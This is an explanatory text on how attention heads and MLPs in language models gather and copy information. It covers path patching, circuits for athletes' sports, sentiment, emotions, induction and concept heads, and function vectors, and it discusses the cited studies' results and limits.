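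Path patching separates direct from indirect effects by changing only what one component passes to another. Replacing head 1's output with its output on "help a person" would lower the score by 2.0 if done only in the MLP's input (the indirect effect) and by 0.5 if done only in the probe's input (the direct effect).

### What attention weights leave out

A head's attention weights are easy to plot, and it is tempting to treat a large weight as evidence that the head moved something important. The head's term in the probe's score shows why this can mislead. In the notation used earlier for attention,

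$$w\cdot o_{h,i} = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,\bigl(w\cdot x_j W_V W_O\bigr)$$

A word's contribution to the score is the attention weight $a_{ij}$ multiplied by a second factor. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the first word of a text and 0.1 on "kill", and the second factor is 0.01 for the first word and 5 for "kill". The first word then contributes 0.009 to the score and "kill" contributes 0.5.

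Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. The product is small where a head copies almost nothing, even if the attention weight is large. It doesn't show whether the copied vector points in the direction that the probe uses.

Even the full formula shows only which position the head read from. The vector $x_j$ may contain information that other heads copied there from earlier words, so a head that attends to a comma may be retrieving the meaning of the preceding clause.

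### How a model combines an athlete's names

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how a language model recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, using athletes whose first name and surname are one token each. The team found that, in this case, attention heads gather the parts of the name and MLPs combine them.

Heads in layers 0 and 1 attend from the surname to the token before it and bring in the first name. The residual stream at the surname then contains roughly the sum of the two names' vectors. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a direction for the athlete's sport. Later heads, including head 20 in layer 16, use that direction to raise the score of the correct answer. A reduced version of the early part of this process, with only the sum of the two names' vectors and these five MLPs, still identified the sport with 86% accuracy on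 a filtered set of athletes.

A sum of name vectors can't identify an athlete's sport by itself, for the same reason that a sum of word weights can't handle "not good". Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan played basketball. If each name added a fixed amount to a basketball score, the scores of the invented athletes "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" would have the same total as those of the two real players, so at least one invented athlete would also score highly.

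The simplest way to combine the names would be a neuron, a single unit of an MLP, that computes $\max(0,\ \text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$. The researchers tested whether neurons do this in one step by measuring what they call the non-linear excess. If $E$ is a neuron's average activation for each combination of names, the excess is

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other}) - E(\text{other, Jordan}) + E(\text{other, other})$$

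The excess is zero if the effects of the names only add up, and positive if the neuron responds specifically to the pair. For neurons that act directly on head 20 in layer 16, the neuron's non-linear step typically produced about 23% of the excess. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier MLPs must have done much of the combining.

Other results are evidence against recall happening in a single step. Blocking what one MLP passes to another damaged the model's recall, especially for paths that started at the MLP in layer 2. The team also measured how much each neuron mattered for nine facts about Michael Jordan, and found almost no correlation between most pairs of facts. A neuron that simply recognised his name should matter for all nine facts.

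One neuron in layer 5 responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, with an AUC of 0.893. But it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". The researchers say they mostly failed to work out how the five MLPs store the facts, which was their larger aim.

This result is good evidence that heads and MLPs do different jobs, but weaker evidence that the model represents a concept. The model has to memorise which pairs of names go with which sport, much as a table of bigrams memorises "not good". The result still goes beyond keyword matching because different names lead to the same internal direction, which later heads can use regardless of the name.

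### Sentiment at commas and full stops

In the athlete circuit, heads only copy information from the previous token. Tigges and colleagues studied information that moves across longer distances in the text. They found a direction that separates positive from negative adjectives in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, then traced how heads move the sentiment information encoded along it.

One prompt used the template "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb] it. Conclusion: This movie is". In GPT-2 Small, the researchers identified nine heads that help to complete it with a word such as "great" or "terrible". Some attend directly from the last position to the adjective and the verb. Others, such as heads 1 and 5 in layer 7, first copy the sentiment to the second occurrence of "movie", and head 5 in layer 8 retrieves it from there. A plot of the layer 8 head's attention would look uninformative,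 because the head attends to "movie", which has no sentiment of its own.

Tigges and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-2.8B, using prompts about two people. One prompt begins "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", followed by a matching sentence about Mary, who loves parties and joins them. Both are then invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "John feels very". The model should score "nervous" higher than "excited". Several heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties". To test whether the comma mattered, they patched in the heads' value vectors from a prompt where the two people's preferences were swapped. They kept the attention weights fixed so that attention couldn't shift away from the patched positions. The table shows the change in the gap between the two answers' scores.

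| Value vectors replaced | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| The whole phrases, with their commas | −75% |
| The phrases without their commas | −38% |
| The two commas only | −37% |

The commas therefore mattered about as much as the words before them. Punctuation became more important with distance. When each statement ended in a full stop and the question followed immediately, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each statement, patching the full stops had 1.15 times the effect.

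These templates are artificial, so the researchers also used one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%.

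Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the ability that depends on this direction passes through commas, since 18 points is nearly half of 38. The commas account for less by their other measure, the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative". Removing the direction everywhere shrank that gap by 71%, while removing it at commas shrank it by 18%, about a quarter as much.

In the template about John and Mary, the model has to find the right person's preference as well as the right sentiment. But it could copy the pleasantness of "loves" or "hates" to a comma without representing the meaning of the whole clause. A fairly simple keyword mechanism could therefore gather information at punctuation too.

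Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they suggest that the model may store such states in the keys and values of earlier tokens and recall them from there. This would resemble the retrieval from commas, though they have not traced a circuit that does it.

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether one direction is enough to represent sentiment. It compares positive and negative versions of the same event across different uses of sentiment, to separate a direction the uses share from parts that depend on the use. Tigges and colleagues had also suspected that their sentiment direction could split into more specific ones.

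### Why a head attends where it does

For example, Tigges and colleagues found a neuron in layer 3 of GPT-2 Small that responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". Head 0 in layer 1 helps activate this neuron. It attends from "hesitate" to the previous token if that token is "not", but not if it is "always". This resembles the hypothetical circuit for "not good".

To explain such a choice in general, we can write the vectors at both positions as sums of dictionary features. Let $f_m(i)$ be the activation of feature $m$ at position $i$ and $d_m$ its direction. Ignoring the rescaling, constant terms and reconstruction error, the attention score before the softmax becomes

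$$\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt d} \approx \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\; \frac{(d_m W_Q)\cdot(d_n W_K)}{\sqrt d}$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at the current position and one at the position the head might attend to. Suppose a head at the second "John" splits its attention between the commas after "John hates parties" and "Mary loves parties". Both commas might get 1 point because they end a clause, and the comma after John's clause might get 3 more because a feature for John is active both there and at the current position. The total scores are then 4 and 1, which the softmax converts to weights of about 95% and 5%.

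This expansion could show how the features for "opposite" change what the heads attend to, a step missing from the antonym study by Lindsey and colleagues. It also gives a way to tell keyword matching from concept matching inside a head. The head is matching words if the pairs with the largest terms involve features for a particular token, and something more general if they involve features that stay active across different wordings. Some induction heads copy tokens, while others copy concepts.

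The quality of the expansion is limited by the quality of the dictionary. If 128 features are active at each position, a single attention score has 16,384 terms, and the reconstruction error adds more unlabeled terms. The softmax also makes the attention weights depend on one another, so a head may attend to a comma because other positions had low scores. The terms explain only where the head attends, not what it copies from there.

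### Circuits for expressing emotions

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked heads and neurons by their contribution to emotions. They wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events without using emotion words, and instructed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to reply to each one with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each emotion, they averaged each layer's activations just before the reply and subtracted the average across all six emotions. The result was a direction for each emotion in each layer.

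To rank the neurons, they multiplied each neuron's activation by how far its output points along the emotion direction, which gives the neuron's own term in the score. To rank the heads, they set one head at a time to zero and measured how much the score changed in the stream immediately after that head's attention step. No other component comes between the head and that point, so the change equals the head's own term with the sign reversed. This ranking measures only direct effects, even though it involves an intervention, so it would undervalue head 1 in the toy model.

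They then tested the rankings on new events. In Llama, removing a few top-ranked heads or neurons per layer sharply lowered the emotion scores, while removing random ones had little effect. Neurons gave similar results in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing the top two neurons in each layer lowered the scores by 71 to 200 points, compared with 0.3 for random neurons.

The ranking of heads worked less well in Qwen, as a table in the appendix shows:

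| Heads removed per layer | Change after removing top-ranked heads (range for six emotions) | Change after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −62 to −153 | −129 |
| 2 | −151 to −225 | −171 |
| 4 | −241 to −355 | −210 |
| 8 | −434 to −562 | −323 |

For five of the six emotions, removing one random head per layer lowered the score more than removing the top-ranked head. The top-ranked heads mattered more for every emotion only when four or more heads per layer were removed. Many heads in Qwen may carry the information, or setting any head to zero may disrupt the model. Replacing a head's output with its mean instead of zero (mean-ablation) would help to separate these explanations.

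Strengthening heads gave clearer results. When Wang and colleagues added the typical difference for an emotion to the top head in each layer, Qwen's scores rose by 17 to 112 points, compared with about 1 point when they used random heads.

The researchers then combined the top heads and neurons into a circuit for each emotion, with an average of ten components per attention or MLP step. When they removed the instruction and strengthened the circuit, Llama's replies expressed the intended emotion 99.65% of the time, according to GPT-4o-mini, compared with 91.22% when they added emotion directions to the residual stream. In Qwen, strengthening the circuits twice as much worked 66% of the time on average, with 100% success for disgust but only 18% for anger. The researchers suspect that safety training makes negative emotions harder to induce in Qwen.

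The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an overlap of 0.056) but more heads (0.454). Wang and colleagues interpret this as shared attention pathways that feed MLPs specific to each emotion, which would fit the pattern in the athlete study. However, each layer of Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons but only 24 heads. Two random selections of ten heads from a layer would have about four in common, so some of the overlap in heads could be due to chance.

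These interventions are good evidence that the components can make the model express an emotion, but weaker evidence that the model recognises one. The descriptions avoided emotion words, but the instruction named the emotion, as in "Always reply in anger", so heads could have copied the word from there. A linear probe already separated the emotion directions perfectly at layer 0, after only one round of attention, which is what we would expect from copying a keyword. Repeating the ranking with events that imply an emotion, and no instruction that names it, would test whether the same heads gather information about its causes.

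### Compensation and disagreement between rankings

A head can look unimportant because other components compensate when researchers remove it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a probe's score, and a head in a later layer adds 0.4 more when the first is removed. The first head's direct effect is 0.5, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.1. Tigges and colleagues name this self-repair as one possible reason why their circuits don't fully account for the models' performance on sentiment.

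If a head has a large direct effect but a small total effect, something later in the model must be compensating for its removal, whether another head, an MLP or the rescaling of the residual stream. A researcher who relied on ablation alone would wrongly conclude that the model had not used the head. Path patching can then locate the cause by holding some of the later components at their original outputs.

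Many circuits also have no clear boundary. Tigges and colleagues found six heads in GPT-2 Small with their usual threshold and the other three only with looser thresholds. When many components contribute to one answer, removing one of them may not change accuracy, because the correct answer still has the highest score. Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore prefer continuous measures such as the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

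The measured effect also depends on the kind of ablation. Replacing the baseball neuron's activation with its average (mean-ablation) raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, but replacing it with zero (zero-ablation) raised the loss to 0.559. A ranking based on zero-ablation could place this neuron well above others that are equally important under mean-ablation.

Every direct effect depends on the direction $w$, and different methods find different directions for the same property. Tigges and colleagues compared five methods in Pythia-1.4B by patching film reviews along each direction. The best direction reversed the model's judgement in 53.5% of cases, and the other four did so in 12% to 17%. The right direction can also depend on whose emotion a head is copying information about. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions for the current speaker's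 emotions are nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. A head could copy information about the user's fear into the assistant's reply and still have a direct effect close to zero if researchers measured it along the direction for the assistant's own fear.

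## Attention heads that copy tokens and heads that copy concepts

When an unfamiliar name appears for the second time in a text, a language model can usually complete it from its first few letters. It could do this by copying the earlier tokens one at a time or by retrieving the whole name as a unit. Researchers have found attention heads that work each way within the same models.

### How an induction head continues a repeated sequence

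An induction head copies single tokens. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token. C followed B the first time, so C is a good prediction for the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses this sequence to explain how two heads in different layers produce that prediction.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous position and copies the identity of the token there.

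| Position | Token | Previous token, copied by the head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |
| 5 | B | A |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, its query comes from the current token, B, and matches keys that contain B as the previous token. Only position 3 has such a key, so the head attends there and copies C, which raises the score of C as the next token.

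*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that one layer would not be enough, because C and the second B at first have no information in common. A single head could match the second B with the first B, at position 2, but copying from that position would predict another B.

An ordinary n-gram table stores sequences from the training data, whereas an induction head finds them in the current text, so it can continue sequences that the model never saw in training. But it still matches strings, so if a text mentions "attorney Smith" and later uses the word "lawyer", the head finds no earlier "lawyer" to match and can't copy "Smith".

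Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads are responsible for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on synthetic token sequences by setting the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. These sequences had no meaning to copy, so the result is weak evidence of how much models rely on induction heads in ordinary text.

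### Matching longer strings

One matching token is often not enough to predict the next token. "New" may have come before "York" in one sentence and "Zealand" in another. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found n-gram heads, which match longer strings.

The researchers trained small transformers on strings from artificial languages. Each language had its own randomly generated machine, which produced strings by moving between hidden states and emitting a token at each step. Every prompt contained strings from one language, and the model had to continue them. The model was tested on new languages, so it could not rely on sequences memorised in training.

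In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. After layer 2, each position contained information about the token before it, so the layer 3 head could collect both the previous token and the one before that. The head in layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens.

With the indices adjusted to include the current token, the attention pattern of an n-gram head is

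$$A_{ij} \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{i-k} = x_{j-1-k} \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, n-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at the current position, and $j$ is an earlier position. With $n = 1$, this is an ordinary induction head. In the text A B C D B E A B, that head would split its attention equally between C and E, because both follow a B. With $n = 2$, the head would attend only to C, because only C follows A B.

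The models' predictions also resembled those of n-gram tables. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), Akyürek and colleagues found that a large transformer's predictions differed by 0.21 from those of a table of three-token sequences and by 0.36 from the true probabilities in the language. On this task, the model therefore behaved more like a string matcher than a system that had worked out the rules. It may still have learned something about the rules, because probes could identify whether two positions came from the same hidden state more accurately in transformers than in other kinds of network.

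String matching also helps models predict ordinary text. When the researchers built n-gram heads into a language model with 340 million parameters, its perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) fell 6.7%, from 16.96 to 15.82.

### Copying "waxwing" as one word

Copying tokens one at a time doesn't explain translation, because a word and its translation often split into different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed that models also have concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name. They compare the two kinds of head to a theory of reading in which people can either sound out letters or recognise words directly. One patient with damage to the sounding-out route read "canary" as "parrot".

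The researchers looked for such heads in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. One of their examples is the bird name "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They compared two prompts:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Random tokens, then "w", "ax", "wing" | The same random tokens, then "w" |
| Corrupted prompt | Different random tokens | Same as in the clean prompt |

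In the clean prompt, the model can find "waxwing" in the first half and continue with "ax", but it has nothing to copy in the corrupted prompt. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the clean run and patched it into the corrupted run. They then measured how much the probability of "ax" rose one position later.

A head that copies only the next token would supply "w" at the patched position. That wouldn't help, because the prompt already contains "w". If the patch makes "ax" more likely, the head must have carried information about more of the word. The concept-copying score of head $h$ is its average effect over a set $C$ of words and names:

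$$\text{ConceptCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Bigl(P(c_2 \mid h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\Bigr)$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token, such as "ax". If the patch raised its probability from 0.001 to 0.003, "waxwing" would add 0.002 to the sum. The token-copying score uses a set $R$ of random token sequences instead, and measures the first token of each:

$$\text{TokenCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Bigl(P(r_1 \mid h \text{ patched}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted})\Bigr)$$

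The two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated, depending on the model, which suggests that copying tokens and copying words are separate roles. As a check, the researchers measured the second token of the random sequences. The largest effects for that token were at most a third as large as for names, so the heads were not simply copying several arbitrary tokens at once.

Individual heads had small effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b, head 1 in layer 14, had a score of 0.0011, about ten times that of the next head. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking heads than for measuring how much a model relies on them.

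High-scoring concept heads were mostly in early to middle layers, while token heads were more often in late ones. The method may exaggerate this difference because the concept score measures a prediction one position after the patch, and information can reach that position only through attention in later layers. A head in the last layer would therefore score zero regardless of what it copied.

The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Its concept heads attend to "ane", where the early layers have already combined the word's tokens. Across the model's heads, the token-copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept-copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the end of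 the word. Some heads did both, so the division isn't strict.

### Removing each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues next tested whether the models need these heads. Each prompt contained a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with the last entry missing. The second list gave translations, synonyms, antonyms or capitalised versions of the words, or repeated them exactly. In another version, both lists contained the same nonsense tokens. The researchers removed the top-ranked heads by mean-ablation and measured the change in accuracy. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

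| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying or capitalising English words | Little change | Little change |

Removing concept heads damaged translation, while removing token heads damaged nonsense copying and left translation intact. Together, these results are stronger evidence than a drop on translation alone, which could have meant only that translation was harder and more easily disrupted. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both results. The models can apparently use either kind of head to copy English words, which would explain why removing one kind had little effect on that task.

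With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly. It changed "in many cases" to "many times", reordered a clause and left out the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line. But it was the only model whose rewritten code was correct, and Pythia's paraphrases were much worse than the others'.

These examples suggest that a model can keep the meaning of a passage while losing its exact wording. They don't show that a concept head copies the meaning of a whole sentence, because a model could copy the meanings of individual words and connect them using its knowledge of grammar. Feucht and colleagues use "concept" for a name or a word made of several tokens, so these heads could carry entries from the kind of bilingual dictionary discussed earlier.

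The separation was also weaker for single-token words. Removing concept heads damaged translation less when the French word was one token long, perhaps because token heads can help copy such words. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads damaged nonsense copying too. In Pythia, removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and may not have fully separated the two roles.

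Concept heads may develop from token-copying heads. Some of OLMo's top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, though this pattern was less clear in Pythia.

### Changing the word but not the language

If concept heads carry meaning, their outputs should be usable in another language. Feucht and colleagues tested this with the translation prompts of Dumas and colleagues, who had patched at the last token and never changed the concept without also changing the language. When Feucht and colleagues patched only the concept heads, the concept changed and the language stayed the same.

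One source prompt asked Llama-2-7b to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and the target prompt asked it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The researchers patched the outputs of the top concept heads from the source run into the target run, at the last token and at each token the model generated. The model then tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, or 8% of the model's 1,024.

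This result passes both the rewording test and the use test for single words, since the same head outputs determine the answer in a language that appears nowhere in the source prompt. The scoring was lenient, though, because an answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted translation or was contained in one, so part of a Chinese word could be enough. The effect was also stronger for some language pairs than for others.

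### Separate directions for meaning and spelling

The weights of these heads can also help to separate meaning from spelling within an activation. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the fact that $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what a head copies. They added up these matrices for the 80 top concept heads in Llama-2-7b to make a "concept lens":

$$L_{\text{concept}} = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{concept heads}} W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

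Multiplying an activation by $L_{\text{concept}}$ extracts the information that these heads would copy. A "token lens" does the same for the token heads.

The researchers tested the lenses on word arithmetic, such as whether Athens − Greece + China gives Beijing. A simplified example shows why a lens might help. Suppose an activation has one entry for being a capital, one that identifies the country and one that reflects spelling:

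| Word | Capital | Country | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Greece | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Beijing | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Athens − Greece + China | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The first two entries of the result match Beijing exactly, but the spelling entry puts the result 5 units from Beijing and only 2.2 from Athens. Without the spelling entry, Beijing is the nearest word.

With the concept lens, accuracy on this kind of arithmetic reached 80%, compared with 47% for the raw activations. The candidate answers were only the words in the same task, not the model's whole vocabulary. The token lens worked better when the relation changed a word's spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Both lenses worked for plural nouns, perhaps because a plural changes both meaning and spelling. For most tasks, each lens outperformed a similar matrix built from all the heads, so the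 choice of heads mattered.

Llama-2-7b therefore keeps information about meaning and spelling in partly separable directions of the same activation. Researchers first demonstrated such arithmetic with static word embeddings, so it isn't evidence that the model combines meanings. The study covered only one model and did not test whether the lenses predict changes in the model's output.

Vector arithmetic fails for opposites because the same vector would have to work in both directions. If adding a vector $v$ turned "possible" into "impossible", adding $v$ again should turn "impossible" back into "possible". Then $2v$ would have to be zero, and so would $v$. To give opposites, a model needs to represent an operation that it can apply to either word.

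### Function vectors carry a task

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), by Eric Todd and colleagues, describes attention heads that carry information about operations such as giving a word's opposite. A prompt might contain the pairs "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by "clean →". The model has to infer the operation and answer "dirty". In a corrupted version, the words in each pair are unrelated, as in "house → cold" and "eagle → small".

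The researchers averaged each head's output over many intact prompts and patched this average, $\bar a_h$, into the corrupted run. A head's causal effect is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y \mid \text{corrupted},\ a_h := \bar a_h) - P(y \mid \text{corrupted})$$

The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs $\bar a_h$ of the heads with the largest effects across many tasks. In GPT-J, an open language model, the researchers used ten heads, mostly in early to middle layers. Adding the antonym vector to a prompt with no examples, such as "fast:", can make a model answer "slow". Some of these heads attend like induction heads, but not all of those do so on other repeated text.

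In their study of copying, Feucht and colleagues also patched function-vector heads between translation prompts and got the opposite result from patching concept heads. When they patched from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model kept the word from the German–Russian prompt but gave it in English. Concept heads thus seem to carry the word, while function-vector heads seem to carry information about what to do with it.

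That contrast depends on the languages. Patching function-vector heads from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese did not change the output to Italian, although concept heads had worked well on this combination. English may be easier to induce because it dominates the training data. The two kinds of head also overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score was also by far the top function-vector head.

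### Do function vectors represent the relation itself?

A function vector for antonyms might represent only the relation between opposites, or it might also include details of the prompt, such as its language. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The prompts used antonym pairs and category pairs, such as "table → furniture", in three formats: open questions in English, the same type of question in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

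The function vectors changed with the prompt format. Vectors for multiple-choice prompts about antonyms were similar to those for multiple-choice prompts about categories, but not to those for open questions about antonyms. Using all three formats to find the 100 heads with the largest causal effects left 89% of the selection unchanged.

The researchers then selected heads by a different method, representational similarity analysis. It compares a head's outputs for every pair of prompts and tests whether pairs that share a relation are more similar than pairs that don't. Here is a simplified example with two hypothetical heads:

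| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Similarity in a format head | Similarity in a concept head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open; antonym, multiple choice | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Category, open; category, multiple choice | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Antonym, open; category, open | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Antonym, multiple choice; category, multiple choice | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Antonym, open; category, multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
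| Antonym, multiple choice; category, open | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A head's score is the rank correlation between its similarities and the "same relation" column. The concept head scores 1 and the format head scores −0.5. In the real models, the highest score was 0.75. Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of the three highest-scoring heads and called the sum a concept vector. These vectors represent a relation between words, whereas the concept heads of Feucht and colleagues copy a particular word.

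The average similarity between concept vectors for the same relation was 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. These figures are high partly because the researchers chose heads whose vectors were similar across formats. A more informative result is that the vectors often represented the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong. They therefore contain more than the upcoming answer, which may be all that Keeman's emotion patches contained.

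Opiełka and colleagues then used the vectors for steering. They mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English–French translation, so that either "import" or a French word could follow "export". Adding a concept vector for antonyms made the antonym more likely, and vectors from French and English prompts worked about equally well. Function vectors from English prompts had a larger effect, but those from French prompts worked less well. Both kinds of vector had almost no effect when they came from multiple-choice prompts.

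Without any examples in the prompt, concept vectors produced the right answer in only 14% of cases in the 8B model and 2% in the 70B model, compared with about 50% and 58% for function vectors.

### No shared vector for "previous" and "next"

The researchers found no such vectors for "previous" and "next". They looked for them using lists, such as days and months, and puzzles in which the model had to name the item before or after a marker. No head scored above 0.16 for these relations. The 70B model still got 98% of the list questions and 62% of the puzzles right, so it must have used other strategies. A table of bigrams could answer many of the list questions, because "Tuesday" often follows "Monday" in ordinary text.

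Such a strategy should fail when the order is unfamiliar. In another task, the model saw how one string of letters changed and had to change a second string in the same way, using an alphabet given in the prompt. Its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with one whose order was slightly altered and zero with more heavily shuffled ones. This fits the explanation that the model relies on memorised sequences, but its accuracy was low even with the normal alphabet, so other parts of the task must also have been difficult. The model could also represent "next" in a non-linear form that the method would miss.

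### Heads that represent a relation and heads that drive the answer

In a larger follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested two Llama and two Qwen models on seven relations: antonyms, categories, translation, synonyms, causes and effects, past tense and plurals. For the same relation, function vectors from open questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions.

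The two kinds of vector came mostly from different heads. The top-20 lists for the two kinds had between zero and four heads in common. The separation was less complete further down the rankings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top-100 lists shared 28 heads, whereas two random selections of 100 heads each from the model's 1,024 would share about ten.

One example from Llama-3.1-70B shows how the vectors differ. The prompt contained examples of both antonyms and French translations, and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2% and gave a higher probability to the start of the French word for "salty". For antonym vectors from each format, the table shows the token whose probability rose most when they were added, and by how many percentage points.

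| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" is probably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet", and the multiple-choice answers began with a bracket. The function vectors therefore included the language and layout of their source prompts, while the concept vectors led to the same English antonym each time. Multiple-choice vectors may have given a stronger result than in the earlier study partly because the researchers this time chose the number of heads and the steering strength that worked best for each model.

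So function vectors pass the use test but fail the rewording test when the format changes. Concept vectors do better on the rewording test, but they seem to influence the answer only when the prompt already contains the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which carry it out, or that they may belong to a separate backup circuit. Both kinds of head occur in similar layers, so their positions don't show which explanation is right. Path patching could test the first explanation by blocking what the concept heads send to the function-vector heads.
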